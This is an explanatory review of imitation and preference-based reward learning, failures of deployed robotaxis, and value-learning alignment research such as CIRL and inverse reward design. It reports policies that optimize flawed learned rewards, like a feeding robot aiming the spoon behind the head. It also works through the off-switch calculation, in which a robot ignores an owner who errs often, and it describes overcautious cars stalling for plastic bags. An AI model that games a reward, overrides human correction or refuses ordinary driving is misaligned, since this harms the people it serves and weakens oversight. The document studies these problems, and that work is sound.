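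Most IRL methods also look for a reward that makes the demonstrator look nearly optimal, so the learner inherits the demonstrator's weaknesses. T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoids this by using demonstrations ranked from worst to best. A network assigns a reward to each moment, and training fits the totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ of two demonstrations to the ranking:

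P(j is better than i) = exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

If two demonstrations have total rewards of 3 and 1, the model gives the higher-scoring one an 88% chance of being better. A reward of zero everywhere would give each demonstration in a pair a 50% chance, so the ranking rules it out. If the reward captures what makes a mediocre attempt better than a terrible one, a robot trained on it with reinforcement learning can keep improving in the same way and outperform all the demonstrations.

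When T-REX learned from demonstrations ranked by their true scores, it beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games and on two of three simulated robots. In Breakout, it scored 221 against the best demonstration's 32, but in Hero, the one game where it fell short, it scored 0 against 13,235. When online workers provided the rankings, judging 63% to 88% of pairs correctly depending on the game, T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. Its largest gain came in Q∗bert, where the learned reward matched the real score poorly and the policy learned to lure an enemy off the edge repeatedly. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the method inferred what the demonstrator wanted.

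Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a person to rank anything. Their method, D-REX, first clones the demonstrator, then replaces a growing share of the clone's actions with random ones and assumes that more randomness means worse behavior. This produces as many ranked examples as the researchers want. They also calculate that if each random comparison rules out half of the remaining possible reward weights, seven comparisons eliminate more than 99% of them, although real comparisons are not random in this sense.

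D-REX scored 77% above the best demonstration on a simulated hopping robot and 418% above it on a running one, though the running robot's only demonstration was poor. In Pong, it did much worse than the cloned policy it started from. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) notes that adding noise may not always make behavior steadily worse in more complex tasks. It also warns that T-REX and D-REX fix the reward before training the policy, so the policy can reach situations the demonstrations never covered.

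### A spoon behind the head

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) examined that danger in three simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward for each task and used it to label the better attempt in each of 52,326 pairs. They trained a network to infer a reward from these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train one policy with the learned reward and another with the true one.

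| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the learned reward favored moving the spoon toward the back of the person's head. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. Nearly all the examples approached from the front, where "smaller d is better" and "closer to zero is better" rank attempts in the same order. The two rules give different rankings only when the spoon goes behind the mouth. For example, "smaller d is better" gives a spoon at d = −10 centimeters a better score than a spoon at the mouth, where d = 0.

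The policy trained by reinforcement learning on the learned reward averaged 277 under that reward, compared with 124 for the policy that fed people properly. The training had therefore worked, but the reward was wrong. Accuracy on held-out comparisons was as misleading here as open-loop scores had been for cars.

Unlike the robot stuck on the mat, which had stopped making progress, the feeding robot moved its spoon skillfully toward the wrong place. Tien and colleagues recommend collecting examples from a wider range of situations and asking for new comparisons as the policy changes. The second remedy resembles DAgger, except that it uses the new data to correct the learned reward rather than the robot's actions directly. They generated their comparisons with a formula, and human judgments would add further errors.

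### Large models and unfamiliar homes

Many robotics teams responded to the narrowness of demonstrations by collecting far more of them. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute trained diffusion policies on about 1,700 hours of robot demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks. The team then trained each policy further on a single task and compared it with a policy trained only on that task.

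The team ran 1,800 real trials, using blind comparisons so that knowing which policy was in control could not bias the results, and 200 simulated trials for nearly every combination of task, policy and conditions. Under normal conditions, the broadly trained models were clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar simulated tasks. When the team changed the conditions, performance fell on most tasks, but the broadly trained models were clearly better on 10 of the 16. Broad training therefore helped most when the situation differed from the demonstrations.

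Without the extra training on a single task, the large models did about as well as the specialists in simulation and worse on some real tasks. The Toyota team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have hurt the models' performance. Even at this scale, the models still had the old failures of cloning. When one of the models with extra training had to turn a cup upside down in simulation, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials.

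Working in a home that the robot has never entered is harder. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in such homes, in tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. Its training data combined demonstrations from several kinds of robots with web data, spoken instructions and examples of choosing the next step of a longer task. Black and colleagues consider this mixture essential for generalizing.

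This is impressive for a system that mainly copies, since every home has its own layout. But a new kitchen still contains familiar things like plates, drawers and a sink, so the result is more like the off-road robot Crusher's success on new ground with familiar terrain than a car's first encounter with a mattress on the highway.

### Corrections and practice on real robots

Physical Intelligence then let its robots learn from their own attempts. *π∗0.6* (2025) calls the method RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies". It works in four steps:

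1. The robot attempts a task, and a person can take over by remote control to correct it.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from the recorded attempts to estimate how well an attempt will go from any given moment.
3. Software uses these estimates to mark each action as better or worse than expected. The difference from what was expected is the action's *advantage*.
4. The policy trains on the data with these marks as an additional input. When the robot works by itself, the input is set to "better".

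Suppose the value function estimates that folding a shirt will take another 40 seconds. If the robot makes a one-second movement and the estimate drops to 35, the movement counts as four seconds better than expected. If the robot misses the sleeve and the estimate rises to 45, the movement counts as worse than expected. The policy can learn from both movements, whereas plain cloning would imitate the miss and the good grasp equally.

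On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. The corrections resemble DAgger's, and the value function provides the measure of progress that the robot with the mat lacked. The method still depends on a reward function that defines a good attempt, so manipulation now also combines copying with a stated objective.

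The marks only record whether an action was better or worse, which limits how hard the policy can optimize for a high value. Exaggerating the difference between "better" and "worse" when the robot acts can push the policy further, but *π∗0.6* warns that this can make the robot's actions extreme and aggressive. Similarly, the plate cracked because the robot optimized a rough measure of success too hard.

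### Humanoids on a production line

In 2026, Google DeepMind tested its models on a humanoid robot in working car factories. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced models that control a humanoid's whole body, down to its fingertips. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that the company's own figures showed that the robots were slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

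Gemini Robotics 2.5 followed on November 10. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, such as tying a bow on a gift box. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% over an earlier model, depending on the type of task. Another Chinese outlet, 智东西, lists some much larger gains in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). The success rate for closing a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, and for sweeping trash into a dustpan from 0% to 52%.

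Gemini Robotics 2.5 also controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. A separate model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials or how fast the robot worked. The published figures measure only results, so readers can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from demonstrations and how much from practice.

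### Trying again instead of looking ahead

A 4% failure rate at intersections would be disastrous for a car, but it is often tolerable for a robot arm, which can try again. If a robot has a 96% chance of placing each of ten parts correctly, it places all ten correctly only 66% of the time. If it detects each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, its chance rises to 99.84% for each part and 98% for all ten.

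Copying has probably gone further in manipulation than in driving mainly because an arm can often recover from its mistakes. A planner's advantage is that it can predict a bad outcome and avoid it. An arm that drops a bracket can see the outcome and pick the bracket up again, so it has less need to predict. In DAgger's guarantee, the most a single wrong action can add to the total cost is often small for an arm. An arm can also usually stop and wait without harm, unlike a car in fast traffic.

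The calculation assumes that the robot recognizes its failure, that the object is still within reach and that the second attempt doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. The robot that kept missing the mat could retry without limit, but retrying didn't help. Retrying doesn't fix a cracked plate either, and a robot that feeds people can't learn by trial and error where it's safe to put a spoon. In tasks like these, an arm needs to predict the results of its actions as much as a car does, and the record of successful copying is much less reassuring.

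## 2022–2026: failures of deployed self-driving systems

A robot arm's mistakes are tolerable because it can try again, which a car on a public road rarely can. By late 2026, several thousand robotaxis were driving in American cities with nobody at the wheel, and millions of private cars could steer themselves while a person supervised. Regulators' files record how these cars fail in traffic, but often omit why the software acted as it did.

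### What the companies disclose

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that the driver has to supervise. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Tesla moved a few years ago to end-to-end learning, in which a network turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026) notes that the training data come from customers' cars. FSD is therefore probably the closest of the large deployed systems to a policy cloned from human drivers, but Tesla does not disclose how much of the training copies drivers and how much uses rewards.

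Wayve, a London company founded in 2017, also uses end-to-end learning and wants to license its system to carmakers. Its engineers argue that hand-written safety rules make a car worse in unusual situations, because nobody can write rules for unforeseen events. Their network instead produces a map of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Wayve says it has tested the system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first. This claim is about how widely the system can drive, not how safely, and Wayve has not yet run a driverless fleet as large as Waymo's. Nissan plans to use the system in a van, but its technology chief told Reuters that it is hard to see how the system makes decisions.

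Waymo has the longest driverless record. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes replacing many small modules with a few large models, which "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". Waymo trains and tests these models in closed-loop simulation, where other traffic reacts to the car. The simulation also makes reinforcement learning possible, as in Waymo's earlier research on combining imitation with rewards.

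Two other systems check the driving. An independent layer in the car checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject it. This layer acts as a safety filter, although Waymo builds it partly with learned models. A separate "Critic" looks for bad driving in the millions of miles the cars drive each week and in tens of billions more in simulation, so that the driving system doesn't evaluate itself. Waymo cites its overall safety record to support these choices, but it isn't possible to tell from that record how much any one of them contributes. The company also told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale".

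### A bad habit that engineers wrote

In early 2022, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars because FSD could pass a stop sign without fully stopping (The Drive, *Tesla Recalls 54,000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*). People often do the same, so this behavior looks like the failure of imitation that Urmson of Aurora warned about.

The files indicate instead that engineers deliberately wrote the human habit into the software as a rule. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, lists the "rolling stop" as a function that Tesla released on October 20, 2020. According to Consumer Reports, the car could roll through an intersection at up to 5.6 miles per hour if visibility was clear, every road into the intersection had a speed limit below 30 miles per hour, and the car detected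 no other vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles.

Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided the next day to disable it. The company knew of no crashes or injuries. Because the behavior was a separate function, Tesla could switch it off with one software update. It would have been harder to remove if a network had learned it from drivers.

### Red lights, fog and missing explanations

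On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.88 million Teslas (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). The agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, a car using FSD approached a red light, continued into the intersection and hit other vehicles.

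In such a crash, the network may have copied people who run red lights, relied on a misleading cue such as the movement of nearby cars, misread the signal, or seen too few intersections of that kind. The public evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened. Knowing the timing of each violation would help, because people mostly run lights that have just turned red. A car that starts from a stop in the middle of a long red light is probably not copying a common habit.

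Poor perception is a more likely explanation in another case. In October 2024, NHTSA began examining whether FSD detects and responds properly to reduced visibility. The inquiry covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, and NHTSA has since upgraded it to an engineering analysis. The objective could also matter here, because a careful driver slows down when they can't see far ahead.

Newer reports are harder to interpret because they don't identify which software was driving. In New Jersey, a Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Tesla's own data confirm that driver assistance was on (Lambert, *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, 2026), but the headline doesn't specify whether it was FSD or Autopilot, the company's simpler system. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes the same uncertainty in partly redacted federal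 records. People outside Tesla therefore can't attribute these deaths to end-to-end learning.

Tesla also has a robotaxi fleet of about 1,000 cars. A petition described in NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) alleges that these cars speed in school zones when the lower limits are in effect. Many human drivers do the same, so imitating them is a plausible cause, but a car would also speed if it missed a sign or did not know the zone's hours. The petition includes three video links and reports no crashes. NHTSA opened a review on October 9, 2026, to decide whether to grant the petition.

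### Waymo's competing priorities

Waymo's recall filings contain more detail about causes. Waymo owns the recalled cars, and it changes their software or restricts where they may drive rather than sending them back to a workshop.

| Failure | Recall filed | Cars | Incidents listed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update |
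| Driving into flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | No driving where and when floods are likely |
| Entering freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Software update and operational changes |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway driving |

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school bus failure involved a long-standing feature of Waymo's software that was meant to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After that change, the system could determine that a car waiting for a stopped bus was in the bus's way and drive the car on to clear the road, even though the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour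 for a bus and then passed it. Waymo finished updating the fleet on November 17 so that remaining stopped took priority over getting out of the way.

The filing does not specify whether the feature was a hand-written rule or a learned behavior. Either way, two of the cars' goals were ranked in the wrong order, and a change to the prediction software exposed the mistake. Nothing in the explanation suggests that the cars had copied human drivers who pass school buses.

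The update was also incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Austin school district had documented 19 violations, and schools in Atlanta had recorded six. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to an unsigned Bot Mutiny blog post, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Its cars could still have passed school buses illegally since then, because a citation requires someone to notice the violation and act on it.

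At least one later incident had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The software had stopped the car correctly and sent the right question, but it acted on a wrong answer. DAgger has the same weakness because it relies on a human expert to label the correct actions, and those labels can be wrong.

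Five human drivers passed the same bus. Recordings of ordinary traffic therefore contain examples of this violation, and a company that trains on those recordings has to filter out the examples or outweigh them.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars did not recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into a closed freeway lane. Waymo says these seven cars may have failed to recognize the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. A planner that penalizes a nearby hazard more than crossing a line of cones can make the second mistake even if it has detected every cone.

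Waymo's update addressed both causes and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. The cars began returning to freeways on June 25. Eight more incidents in closed lanes occurred between October 1 and November 6, followed by three on November 9, as Rivers reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). None of these eleven incidents caused a collision or injury. Another car drove onto the shoulder to get past police who were holding back traffic. California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide.

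The flooded road is the case most like the mattress on the highway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo car on a 40-mile-per-hour road detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove into it. The car apparently treated the water as a reason to slow down but not to stop, which suggests a missing or badly weighted penalty. The filing doesn't show whether engineers had left flooding out of the objective or the training data contained too few floods. As an interim remedy, Waymo kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, which avoids the situation but doesn't teach the cars how to handle it.

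The independent layer that Waymo described in August 2026 should make some of these errors less likely, but the closed-lane incidents of October and November happened afterward. The layer can reject a path only if it detects what is wrong with it. Perhaps it did not treat entering those lanes as a violation, or perhaps it relied on the same mistaken picture of the road as the rest of the system. Waymo has not explained which.

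Waymo's second recall of November 2026 involved cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. In August, the company had used an officer's hand signals as its example of how vision-language models help a car understand a scene. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports both recalls. It is unclear from public accounts whether the cars misread the gestures or recognized them correctly but gave them too little weight.

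### Safety responses that misfired

The clearest example of a written rule causing harm comes from Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. In San Francisco on October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month. It said in its filing that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and had ordered the car out of traffic instead of keeping it still. Pulling over is reasonable after another car scrapes a door, but it was dangerous here because the software had misjudged the crash and had not detected the person under the car. Cruise's explanation did not involve imitation or an inferred goal. A rule requiring the car to find the pedestrian before moving again might have prevented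 the dragging, even if the software had still misjudged the type of impact.

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked streets and the company temporarily suspended service, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. The cars looked much like the cloned research cars that stopped and never restarted, but Waymo attributed the problem to delays in getting answers from remote staff. It said its cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asked staff for confirmation first, and the outage produced too many requests at once for staff to answer promptly.

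Asking for help works well when one traffic light fails and only a few cars need an answer. When lights fail across a city, every car needs help at about the same time, and the cars waiting for it block the streets. A test of one car at one dark intersection would not have revealed this problem.

### What the crash rates measure

Waymo says that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats in reporting the recalls. If it is even roughly right, the fleet that had these failures is still much safer than human drivers on the roads where it operates. But the figure comes from the company, and it depends on comparing the cars with people who drive on similar streets in similar weather, and on counting the same kinds of crash for both. Each time Waymo stops driving on freeways or flood-prone roads, the human figures have to exclude those roads too.

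Even 200 million miles is a small sample for estimating a death rate. The US average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, or about 2.4 over that distance. A fleet with the same death rate would have about a 9% chance of no deaths in 200 million miles. The national average also includes fast rural roads, where robotaxis seldom drive.

A crash rate also omits dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. None of the incidents in Waymo's school bus recall count toward it, because none ended in a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes the company's chief safety officer as confident that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. That may be true, given how many human drivers passed the bus in Austin. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people commit this violation before it decided on the recall,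 but the recall report gives no figures.

One crash is also not enough to tell whether a human would have done better. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The NTSB reports minor injuries and is still investigating the cause. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that the cars follow the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have done more harm.

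Tesla's statistics are harder to use. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA, citing a Reuters investigation and calling the analysis behind the company's safety claims "weak and misleading". In addition, the crash rate of any supervised system measures the software and the driver together. If drivers catch 99 of every 100 mistakes that would otherwise cause a crash, the software alone would crash 100 times as often as the statistics indicate.

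Dividing the 58 reports of traffic violations by 2.88 million cars would not give a useful rate either, because the car count includes cars whose owners seldom turn FSD on, and many violations probably go unreported.

### Why the fleets cannot be ranked by learning method

Waymo's record compared with Tesla's does not prove that rules and rewards work better than copying, because any of several other differences between the companies could affect their crash rates. Waymo's cars combine cameras, lidar and radar, while Tesla's rely on cameras alone. Waymo prepares detailed maps before it opens a service, and its cars can consult remote staff. It also decides where and when they drive, whereas a Tesla owner can turn on FSD on a foggy road that Waymo would avoid.

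Waymo uses end-to-end learning alongside its maps and rules, so its record cannot be attributed to one method alone. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop but are not clearly safer or less safe than traditional ones.

Counting recalls would also be misleading because a company that investigates and reports its failures can look worse than one whose records are redacted. Waymo's filings describe individual events and often suggest a cause, while important details of Tesla's crashes remain hidden.

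Waymo also argues that improving a driver-assistance system until it no longer needs a driver is a "false summit", because a car can't learn from supervised miles what it learns when nobody is there to take over. This may be true, but Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, and the comparison again doesn't separate the effect of supervision from that of the learning method.

A fair comparison of planners would test them in the same car, with the same sensors and maps, on the same streets. Motional's road tests in Las Vegas came fairly close to this, but they were short. Comparing rare failures would take millions of miles of such testing, and no company has published a test that long.

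## 2015–2020: can an AI infer what people want?

A self-driving company can use an inferred cost function without knowing whether it matches what drivers care about, as long as the car drives well. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this use of inverse reinforcement learning from a more ambitious one, learning a person's true preferences. Alignment researchers became interested in the more ambitious use around 2015.

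*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) was the basis for an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It argues that it may be impractical to write out human preferences for a system that acts in many areas of life. Even encoding a body of law literally was far out of reach, it argues, and would work badly because legislators expect people to apply laws flexibly. The article mentions inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a single sentence, saying it "may offer a viable approach".

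### Russell's three principles

Stuart Russell, who had introduced IRL with Andrew Ng, built a broader proposal on it. CHAI's *Stuart Russell at TED 2017* (2017), a notice from a research center at Berkeley, announced a public talk on the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. People can seldom specify their objectives completely, so he proposes three principles instead:

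1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

The second principle is unusual because most AI researchers kept treating the objective as known, even after they accepted in the 1980s that machines must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of their actions.

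A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them overrule it. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that its plan is worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Carrying out the plan is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner knows which case is true and will switch the robot off if the plan is bad, letting the owner decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting for the owner's decision.

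Deferring to the owner is worth less if the owner makes mistakes. If the owner chooses wrongly with probability e in either case, it is worth 6 − 10e. When e is above 40%, the robot does better by ignoring the owner. How much the robot defers therefore depends on how often it assumes the owner is wrong.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL; Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the proposal into a game. At each step, a human and a robot see the current state s and choose actions a_H and a_R. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for the human's preferences, which only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act.

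In CIRL, if a person makes coffee every morning, the robot's goal is for the person to have coffee. If the robot instead adopted the person's reward as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself.

The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that runs ordinary IRL then infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, the human's own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

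The best way to demonstrate a task to a robot can differ from the best way to perform it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues confirmed this in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. The teaching demonstrator also visited other good places, and robots that learned from it performed better. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment didn't test how well people would teach.

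*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that a robot and a human work together much more successfully when the human teaches the robot. In a simulated cooking task, the two had to prepare the right recipe together. When the human taught, they succeeded in at least 75% of runs, whatever the robot assumed about the human. When the human acted as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning expects, but somewhat randomly, they succeeded in only 36% to 48%. Most recordings of driving come from people who are trying to get somewhere and aren't thinking about teaching a machine.

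A robot can also wrongly assume that a person is trying to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human* (2019) compares two mismatches in games where a human and a robot share a reward. A robot that takes actions at face value does better with a human who is teaching than a robot that expects teaching does with a human who isn't. Designers who don't know whether people will teach therefore have some reason to build the literal robot.

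### A written reward as evidence

Engineers' stated rewards can also leave things out. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence about what its designers meant. They assumed that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in the environments they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · V)

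V is the average true reward a robot would earn in the training environment by following the written reward. The number β represents how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written one.

In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target. She prefers dirt paths to grass, and her training map contains only those two kinds of ground. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice forgot to mention. Since the training map has no lava, V is the same whether the true reward for lava is terrible or excellent. Alice's written reward therefore doesn't change the robot's probabilities for the true reward of lava.

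Suppose the robot considers −10, 0 and +10 equally likely as the value of a lava square, and a shortcut across two such squares saves six steps, each with a penalty of 1. A robot that takes the written reward literally counts lava as 0 and takes the shortcut. A robot that maximizes the average reward also takes the shortcut, because the average value of lava is 0. A robot that plans for the worst case compares a gain of 6 with a loss of 20 and goes around. The robot therefore has to plan cautiously as well as be uncertain. The same approach would help with the stopped truck on an empty road, where ordinary IRL left the collision penalty at its starting value of zero.

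In simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, cautious robots that used this method entered lava much less often than literal ones. In some tests, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square and no label for lava. The method still worked well when Alice's reward used those measurements directly. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target. For the cautious robots, the true reward was harder to infer because they had to work from behavior planned on the classifier's labels instead of the raw measurements.

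Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot planning for the worst case would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Such caution can be a nuisance on a road. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes getting stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. Those cars were following a programmed rule to avoid moving objects, but a car that avoided everything unfamiliar would stop at least as often.

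The robot could be less cautious if it had more evidence of what its designers intended. It could ask them about lava when it sees some. Designers could also write a separate reward for each of several environments, and *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) shows how to combine these by treating each as an observation of one true reward. Neither remedy helps with a hazard that the robot can't distinguish from ordinary ground.

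### Telling preferences from mistakes

All these methods assume that people act, teach or write rewards more or less sensibly. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano supposes that data and computing power are unlimited, so that a table could list what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. He considers it a wide-open problem to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants.

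Predicting the person's behavior perfectly doesn't solve the problem, because acting on that prediction leads to "human mimicry and no farther". To do better than the person, a machine has to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, so he considers the model of human error the main part of the problem. He thinks a simple error model can be good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

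That fits what happened with Crusher and on the roads. The off-road team could get slightly better costs by discarding moments that fitted badly, because people mostly agree on what good driving is. But a recording of a driver who rolls through stop signs doesn't show whether the driver is careless or has a considered preference for saving time.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) made the problem precise in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward R and a *planner* p, which is whatever turns the reward into behavior, including all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and for any reward, some planner produces that policy.

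Consider a driver who rolls through an empty stop sign but brakes for a pedestrian. All five explanations in this table predict exactly that behavior:

| How the driver chooses | What the driver wants | What a machine that optimizes this reward does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensibly, but with too much haste at stop signs | Safety and obeying the law | Stops at the sign, brakes for the pedestrian |
| Rolls and brakes regardless of the reward | Nothing: every action earns 0 | Anything |
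| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for rolling and for braking, 0 for anything else | Copies the driver |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for rolling and for braking, 0 for anything else | Stops at the sign, drives at the pedestrian |
| As in the first row, but aiming for the opposite of the reward | Danger and breaking the law | Rolls through the sign, drives at the pedestrian |

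The third explanation is behavior cloning written as a reward, so an IRL system that settled on it would have inferred nothing about why the driver brakes.

More recordings can't eliminate any of these explanations, because each one can match the driver's behavior in every situation. With a rational demonstrator, observations under different dynamics can narrow down the reward.

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation can be turned into the driver's policy in one short step, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines turn that policy into the second, third or fourth explanation, so those three are at most slightly longer than the shortest possible explanation. The fifth only adds two minus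 signs to the first, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Their proof also assumes a programming language that can express operations such as "take the opposite" briefly. Even with these caveats, simplicity fails as a method because the problem of the reversed signs remains.

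### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Researchers can accept this result and write down a model of human error, but the model will never be exactly right. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* examines how much such errors matter. A learner that assumes people act optimally has no guarantee of inferring their goals correctly if they depart from optimal behavior at all. A model that tolerates more error assumes that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. It still identifies the best behavior correctly as long as people choose the best action more often than any other. But it ranks all other behavior correctly only if it is wrong only about how random people's choices are.

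Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that the inferred reward can be almost unrelated to the true one if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or how actions change the world.

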